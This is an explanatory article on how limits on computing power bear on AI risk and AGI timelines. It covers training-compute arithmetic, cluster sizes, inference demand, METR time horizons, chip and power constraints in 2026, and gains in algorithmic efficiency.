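# Compute limits and AI risk: which threats depend on large clusters

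## What does a large cluster make possible?

Computing power, or compute, is one of the three main inputs to modern artificial intelligence, along with data and algorithms. Companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can buy or rent that many. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such policies are based on the idea that limiting access to chips can also limit the dangers of AI.

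A shortage of chips matters more for some threats than for others, and it may matter at one stage of a threat and not at the next. Nobody has trained a frontier model on a desktop computer, but a laptop can run a language model that writes passable fraudulent emails, and a chip inside a camera can recognise faces.

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the total to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle. The machine here is usually the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia has sold since 2022. Its peak speed is just under 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second.

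Besides doing arithmetic, a chip must hold numbers in memory and move them over connections. When the connections are slow, the arithmetic units stand idle. The same is true of a cluster, a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so a thousand H100s in a thousand offices are not a cluster. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed this traffic between processors among the limits on very large training runs, along with cost and the supply of chips.

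A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) compares them to knobs, which number in the trillions in the largest models and start at random settings. Training gives the model part of a sentence, compares its guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the guess. The computers repeat this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process and in the later stages that refine the model.

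By convention, that total covers only the final run. Small trial models, failed attempts and tests of rival methods come before it and use experiment compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that laboratories run trials because they want to be sure of a method before committing to a long and expensive run. The trials can use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks chips and training runs, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

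Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. Each question takes very little, but the total for a popular product is enormous. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half to run inference for about a billion users.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A short formula gives the approximate training compute of most language models:

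$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a language model takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which takes 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much, 4N. The total is about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

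Many recent models contain separate groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's database guide, *Estimation*, explains that N should count only the active parameters in these models. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has no such groups, so all 405 billion of its parameters count. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models.

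The formula has gaps, which have grown as developers have changed how they build and use models. One is that it leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could reasonably omit this because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. By their fuller formula, in a model of their plain design with an internal width of 10,000, it adds less than 1% to the compute per token at that length. At 262,000 tokens, a length at which agents (models that pursue a task over many steps with tools) may work, it roughly triples the compute per token. Newer designs reduce this addition, but outsiders often cannot tell by how much.

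Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Much of the work is generating attempts. This generated text is not counted in the size of any dataset, so an outsider has no D to put into the formula. The stage also uses chips less fully. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in ordinary pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of FLOP takes twice as long in reinforcement learning on the same chips.

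This shift has already made it harder to compare models by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had moved its effort to the stages after pre-training. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably still rose. OpenAI has since published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The episode is a reason to distrust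 pre-training FLOP as a measure of ability, but pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3, so the measure is still worth considering.

The rule also says nothing about how often someone runs the finished model. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give a 99.4% chance of at least one success, though the user still needs some way to recognise it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) builds this into a formula for P, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

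$$-\log P = u + vN^{-w} + xD^{-y}$$

The terms with N and D shrink as the model and its training text grow, while u remains however large they get. The constants u, v, w, x and y all depend on k, the number of attempts. So two users of the same model, with the same training compute, can get quite different results if one makes more attempts.

### A thousand chips against the frontier

Still, 6ND and its hardware equivalent (chips × speed × time) give the right order of magnitude for what a cluster can create. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, for example, would cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China and that does arithmetic at the same speed. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI, so 40% is a fair assumption. At that rate, the cluster delivers 1,000 × 9.89 ×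 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. It would also have been enough to train DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen-2, two Chinese models from 2024 that took 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. But a thousand chips provide far less compute than the largest training runs use. The table compares the cluster with models from 2018 to 2026. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish each run in nine months, also at 40% use.

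| Model | Training FLOP | Source of figure | Time on 1,000 H100s | H100s for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Internazionale | under a minute | 1 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10²¹ | Internazionale | 3.5 hours | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Internazionale | 76 days | 280 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 585 days | 2,200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 3 years | 4,100 |
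| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | 40 years | 54,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | Internazionale | about 80 years | 108,000 |

No developer would train a model for 40 years, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a rival who started later would finish first. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. A developer who wants a model on the scale of Grok 4 therefore needs roughly 54,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, at the same time.

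The estimates for the closed models come from outsiders and are rough. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, meaning the true figure may be 31 times higher or lower, while its separate list of large models labels the same estimate "Low-precision". When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch infers compute from test scores. In checks on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not work for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect the extra compute they use on each answer.

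Two ways of calculating how long 1,000 H100 chips would take to train xAI's Grok 4 give different answers, 40 years and 28 years. The lower figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that training took 246 million H100-hours. For the two figures to agree, the chips would have had to run at 57% of the peak assumed above, which is higher than the usual range. Both figures rely largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague.

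The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, is newer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces it to a New York Times article of October 2026. Reports about the training hardware allow a rough check. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. If these were Nvidia GB200 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and ran at 40% utilization, the total would be between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. With H100s it would be less than half that. The agreement with the published estimate is encouraging, but that estimate may rest on the same hardware reports.

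Musk's SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, rates it as the largest known AI data centre, equal to 1.5 million H100s. If one job could use the whole site at 40% utilisation, a run the size of Astra's would take about 20 days and one the size of GPT-4's less than ten hours. Companies are unlikely to devote a whole site to one run, and the more practical advantage is that they can do many large runs at once. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. Developers with a thousand chips must choose their experiments much more carefully and have little room for mistakes.

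### Creating a system, running it, and running it at scale

Creating a system requires the compute for a training run only once. Judging a threat also requires knowing how much compute it takes to run a single copy, and how much it takes to run enough copies to do serious harm. These two amounts can differ greatly. One copy may be enough for a person who wants instructions for making a toxin, while a state that wants to watch every street needs processors for every camera.

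Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes. The model must therefore process 3D tokens, three times its training text, before running it has used as much compute as training it. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 47 trillion tokens. No single user comes near that number, but a company that serves a billion people can.

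Running one copy of a model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. At one byte per parameter, Llama's 405 billion parameters take up 405 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a single server with eight of them is enough. Training the same model in a reasonable time required thousands of chips.

FLOP per second is a poor guide to the hardware needed for larger numbers of copies. Epoch AI's index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming that each request draws on 262,000 tokens of earlier text. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight of the older H200s, although its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. Memory, the speed of access to it and the links between chips account for much of the difference. The index measures potential output, and in a test with the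 model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half of its calculated figure. The index still shows that a server can work on many requests together, so a thousand agents do not need a thousand servers. They do need far more hardware than one agent, and they need more as their tasks get longer.

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are a file that anyone with enough storage can copy, so a thief who steals them pays nothing for training. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, which makes a stolen model useful to people who could never have trained it. The thief still needs a suitable server to run the model, and a whole data centre to keep a million agents working. To develop a better model, the thief would also still have to do the necessary experiments and training runs.

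Some developers publish a model's weights themselves. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on private hardware and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. When a company instead offers access over the internet, customers send questions to a model on the company's own machines, pay by use, and lose the service if the company closes their account.

A developer without access to a strong model's weights can still copy some of its ability through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training a second model on the answers. The first model required a large training run, but the developer of the second pays only for the answers and a smaller run. The second model is usually smaller too, so running each copy takes less memory and fewer FLOP per token.

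Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a fixed level of performance requires. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI looked for the smallest training run that later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that they found a 44-fold reduction in compute by 2020. If a new method halves the FLOP that a job needs, 1,000 chips can do what previously took 2,000. But the owner of 100,000 chips can adopt the same method and use the freed compute for a more capable model.

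## Is computing power the main barrier to AGI?

AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and researchers disagree about what is still needed to build it. Epoch AI has made the most detailed case that compute drives progress, and that the supply of chips and electricity therefore determines how fast AI advances. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, thinks that one gaming PC could probably run a human-level mind and that only the algorithm is missing. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that language models will never become AGI, however many chips their developers have.

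If progress toward AGI depends mainly on compute, a country without chips will get AGI late. If only an algorithm is missing, a shortage of chips gives little protection once somebody finds and publishes it. And if LeCun is right, the largest clusters are training a kind of model that won't lead to AGI.

### More compute, better models

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a small power of the training compute, C, provided that developers strike a good balance between the size of the model and the amount of text:

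$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's loss by only about 11%. The improvement is predictable, so companies could estimate the return on a large training run before paying for it. The law can't be used to calculate how much compute AGI needs, because nobody knows at what loss a model could do a scientist's job.

Companies have kept paying for more computing power. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

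In 2022, CSET thought that growth in compute might already be slowing, and it was almost certain that developers could not sustain the previous decade's pace. It cited a 2020 model that used 600,000 times the compute of a well-known 2012 model, which works out to growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Compute has grown at nearly the same rate since then. CSET was right that the much steeper trend OpenAI's researchers measured in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, would not last. The obstacles it listed were also real, but it underestimated how much companies would spend to get around them.

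In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four limits on the size of a training run and estimated how large a run each would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
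| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

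The supply of text limits how much compute a developer can use well, because a larger training run needs more text as well as a bigger model. A common recipe uses about 20 tokens for each parameter. Training compute is about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With N = D/20, this becomes 0.3D², so 400 trillion tokens support a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the bottom of Epoch's range.

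Latency also limits the size of training runs, and buying more chips doesn't remove that limit. A model learns from text in batches, and each batch has to pass through all the layers and back before the next can start. More chips allow larger batches, but past a certain size the extra text adds little to what the model learns from each batch, so larger models need more batches in sequence. Eventually the run takes too long, though Epoch estimates that this would happen only at a scale well above anything it expects by 2030.

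If the estimates are right, training runs have recently grown less than fivefold a year. Training compute rose about fifty-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or roughly threefold a year. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year. The estimates are too rough for the difference between threefold and 3.5-fold to mean much.

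The largest training run does not always produce the best model. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller run. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Epoch's view, but it fits a broader version that counts all of a laboratory's compute, including experiments.

A similar dispute has started over Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more than half came from growth in experiment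 compute. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both explanations fit the idea that a laboratory's whole stock of compute matters more than its last training run.

### What it would take to run a brain

One of the methods in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is to count the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between those cells, and on average each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100,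 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that less computing power would be enough, even for an AI that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He takes a lower count of signals, at most 10¹⁴ a second, and allows one FLOP for each, because the parts of a nerve cell seem to him to do little more than a few logical ANDs and ORs. That comes to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but he thinks the true need is lower because an AI could use the brain's method directly instead of simulating nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Byrnes guesses that using the brain's method directly would reduce the computation by a factor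 of perhaps 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number.

The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes argues that it holds no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, has 24 gigabytes of memory. He therefore gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run human-level AGI at human speed, after a few years of work to make the algorithm efficient.

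The median estimate from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. About 300 H100s running at peak speed would provide that. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were imagining an enormous language model and had a lower standard of intelligence in mind than von Neumann's.

Even the higher figure is small compared with the computing power of a modern data centre, so a chip shortage is unlikely to prevent anyone from running a single AGI if one existed. But these estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a mind, and exclude what is needed to train it and to find out how to build it.

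A person's life gives a rough comparison for training compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do the same in four weeks. Training GPT-3.5 took more than twice as much compute, and training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as much. Either current methods get far less out of each operation than a child does, or the child is born with a great deal already built in by evolution. Byrnes similarly notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude smaller for brains than for language models, and he has no great explanation for this.

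The compute needed to find the algorithm is harder to estimate. Byrnes thinks a startup or university group could plausibly find it, since people run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. But frontier companies use most of their research compute for experiments, which suggests that they can't learn everything from small trials. Still, they are mostly improving a method they already have, so their compute use is weak evidence of how much it would take to discover a different one.

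If Byrnes is right about the hardware, controlling who can use it to build AGI would be hard. Regulators could conceivably monitor a few sites with thousands of data-centre chips each, but about 130,000 RTX 4090s had already been sold when he wrote, apparently mostly to gamers.

### Could language models be a dead end?

LeCun mainly objects that text is a poor record of the world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. Much of what the child learns from seeing, such as how objects move and fall, is rarely written down. He wants machines that learn from video to predict how the world will change and that use those predictions to plan.

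He has also argued that errors pile up. Suppose a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token and can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on track is then

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, 37% of 1,000-token answers contain no errors, but fewer than one in 20,000 10,000-token answers do. This formula is a fair description of a model that cannot check its work. It overstates the difficulty of long tasks for agents, because an agent that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and revise it.

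Some of LeCun's specific predictions have failed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. This doesn't refute the broader claim, because a model may learn thousands of such facts from text and still lack something that AGI requires.

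That "something" is difficult to test. METR's latest results offer the best evidence for it, and they are mixed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models keep improving exponentially at work that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning suits tasks with a clear right answer, and nobody can tell for months or years whether a research direction was the right choice. This may be a lasting flaw in the method, or models may just improve at such tasks last.

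If LeCun is right, compute will still matter, because his alternative would also need training, and it would train on video, which contains far more data than text. Owners of today's clusters could use them for the new method, though they would lose the head start their language models gave them.

### How METR measures agents

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is meant to express the progress of AI agents in familiar units. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length here means the time skilled people take, not the time the model spends working.

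METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released less than two and a half years later. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

METR's test has been getting too easy for models. In January, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded set nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, METR cannot tell how much more the model could do. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

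Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been easier for that reason.

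METR's exact time horizon estimates are also uncertain, more so than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

The biggest doubt about the measure is how well it reflects ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take months involve other people and changing goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter. He reports that OpenAI's own horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The OpenAI data cover only a few months at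 one company, but they come from real work.

### Do longer tasks cost too much?

METR's chart doesn't show what the work costs. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, the number of parameters in the leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Since running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, compute per task grew about 400-million-fold, before any savings from sparser designs and better methods. If the length of tasks and their cost both triple each year, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before, but if cost grows faster than length, agents will eventually cost more than the people they might replace.

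Ord's worry comes from how recent models have improved. As gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises it, reinforcement learning helps mainly by getting models to reason for longer, and while a company pays for training once, somebody pays for the longer reasoning at every use. The training is also expensive. From charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model in 2024, Ord estimated that getting the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute gives requires about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

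Developers could easily scale up reinforcement learning while it used a tiny share of their training compute. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and barely raise the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up half, another tenfold increase requires a cluster more than five times the size or a much longer run. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

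So far, costs have not risen in the way Ord feared. Redwood Research compared the cost of using models with the cost of paying people to do the same tasks, and found that the ratio at each model's 50% horizon has not increased from one frontier model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Even when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. According to gu-log, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the price of reaching a given score on a difficult mathematics test falls five- to tenfold a year.

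For tasks like METR's, Redwood's argument is stronger. An agent that costs a few per cent of a person's wage could become much more expensive and still cost less than the person. But Ord is also describing the price of the next improvement, which could be high even if present abilities are cheap. A low price per task can also add to the strain on the chip supply, because it encourages people to run far more agents.

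### The squeeze in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China. To write each token, a rack of 72 chips has to read about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes just under a millisecond, but one read can serve many users at once. With requests of 8,000 tokens, adding users raises total output until there are about 870 of them. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the gain stops at about 130 users because of the arithmetic needed to process the earlier text.

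Capacity depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch put total capacity at 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that coding agents easily reach. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Epoch expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while its proxies for demand were growing about tenfold.

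Epoch stresses that the proxies are imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the traffic goes to small models, and software keeps making a given ability cheaper to serve. A newer estimate of supply growth is also higher. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. The growth in agent capacity is still less than half the growth in demand, if demand has kept its earlier pace. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic had cut what its customers could use at busy times.

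Manufacturers cannot simply make more AI chips. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components, according to Epoch AI. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports that Micron, a large memory maker, has contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year, and that Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has filled nearly all its 2027 capacity. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns in the same article that several chipmakers may be counting on the same few customers. Chips also need buildings and power, and there is a limit to how quickly anyone can open data centres.

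Electricity remains a longer-term worry. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported Epoch's projection that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, which is more than the largest power station in the United States can produce. Companies can spread the load over several sites, but they then need permission to build at each one.

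That permission has become harder to get. Money and politics have replaced equipment and energy as the main obstacles, according to a November column in Mint. Opposition to data centres was a prominent issue in the American midterm elections. In Texas, a main site of new construction, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants new permits to come with more local control and concessions from owners. Existing permits are safe, so any effect on compute supply will take time to appear.

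Lenders have also become more cautious, especially towards the smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily to buy chips. Bonds issued in September by one such company, CoreWeave, were trading at 67 cents on the dollar by November. The largest companies can still borrow, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt in its first offering since 2017. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025, had expected growth to continue through the decade but listed investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons it might not. Both have since become less favourable, but customers are still spending. The column cites an estimate that businesses spent $177 billion on AI services in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $33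 billion in all of 2025.

### Slower progress or none

The leading laboratories can keep growing for a while even if the industry slows, by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. They may reach that limit sooner, because Epoch finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

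To keep quadrupling beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. It does not expect a "wall", though, because even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could still train new models.

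The effect of such a slowdown on AGI depends on how much more compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. If it needs a training run 1,000 times larger than today's, developers would reach that size in a little over four years at fivefold annual growth, or seven and a half years at 2.5-fold growth. If spending stopped growing and only chips' performance per dollar improved, by the 30% a year that Epoch takes as the historical rate, they would need about 26 years. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date by different reasoning, arguing that repeating this decade's increase in pre-training compute will take until around 2050 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

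None of these cases makes AGI impossible, and the longest would give governments decades to prepare. Only a flaw in the method itself, of the kind LeCun suspects, would stop developers altogether, and only until someone found a better method. The 26-year wait also depends on AGI continuing to need the same 1,000-fold increase in compute. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, and chips keep improving by 30% a year, the wait falls to about seven years.

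## Can better software make up for missing chips?

The estimate of a seven-year wait for AGI assumes that researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. Most measured rates of improvement in algorithmic efficiency are faster, and the fastest is a sixtyfold reduction in compute per year. If that rate were correct and applied to every developer, a chip shortage would delay a determined developer by little more than a year.

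### How fast the compute requirement falls

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They began with a scaling law for the loss, L:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

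N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. To account for progress over time, the fitted equation gives each parameter and each token more weight every year, at rates estimated from the data. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

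Between 2014 and 2023, this rate compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed, while the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold. Even by this estimate, hardware contributed more than software. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warn that their results are not good evidence that anyone can train a tiny model to match a huge one.

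Other figures from that time are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open-weight models.

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They then assumed that a model's ability, a, rises with the logarithm of its training compute, C:

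$$a = k \ln C + b$$

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for how much a developer gains from extra compute without changing the method. Measuring k requires models of several sizes trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's gain through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

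That sixfold rate depends heavily on k. In the Llama 3.1 family, k is only 0.12. If extra compute adds that little ability, matching each improvement in method takes a great deal of compute, and the estimate rises to about twentyfold a year. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

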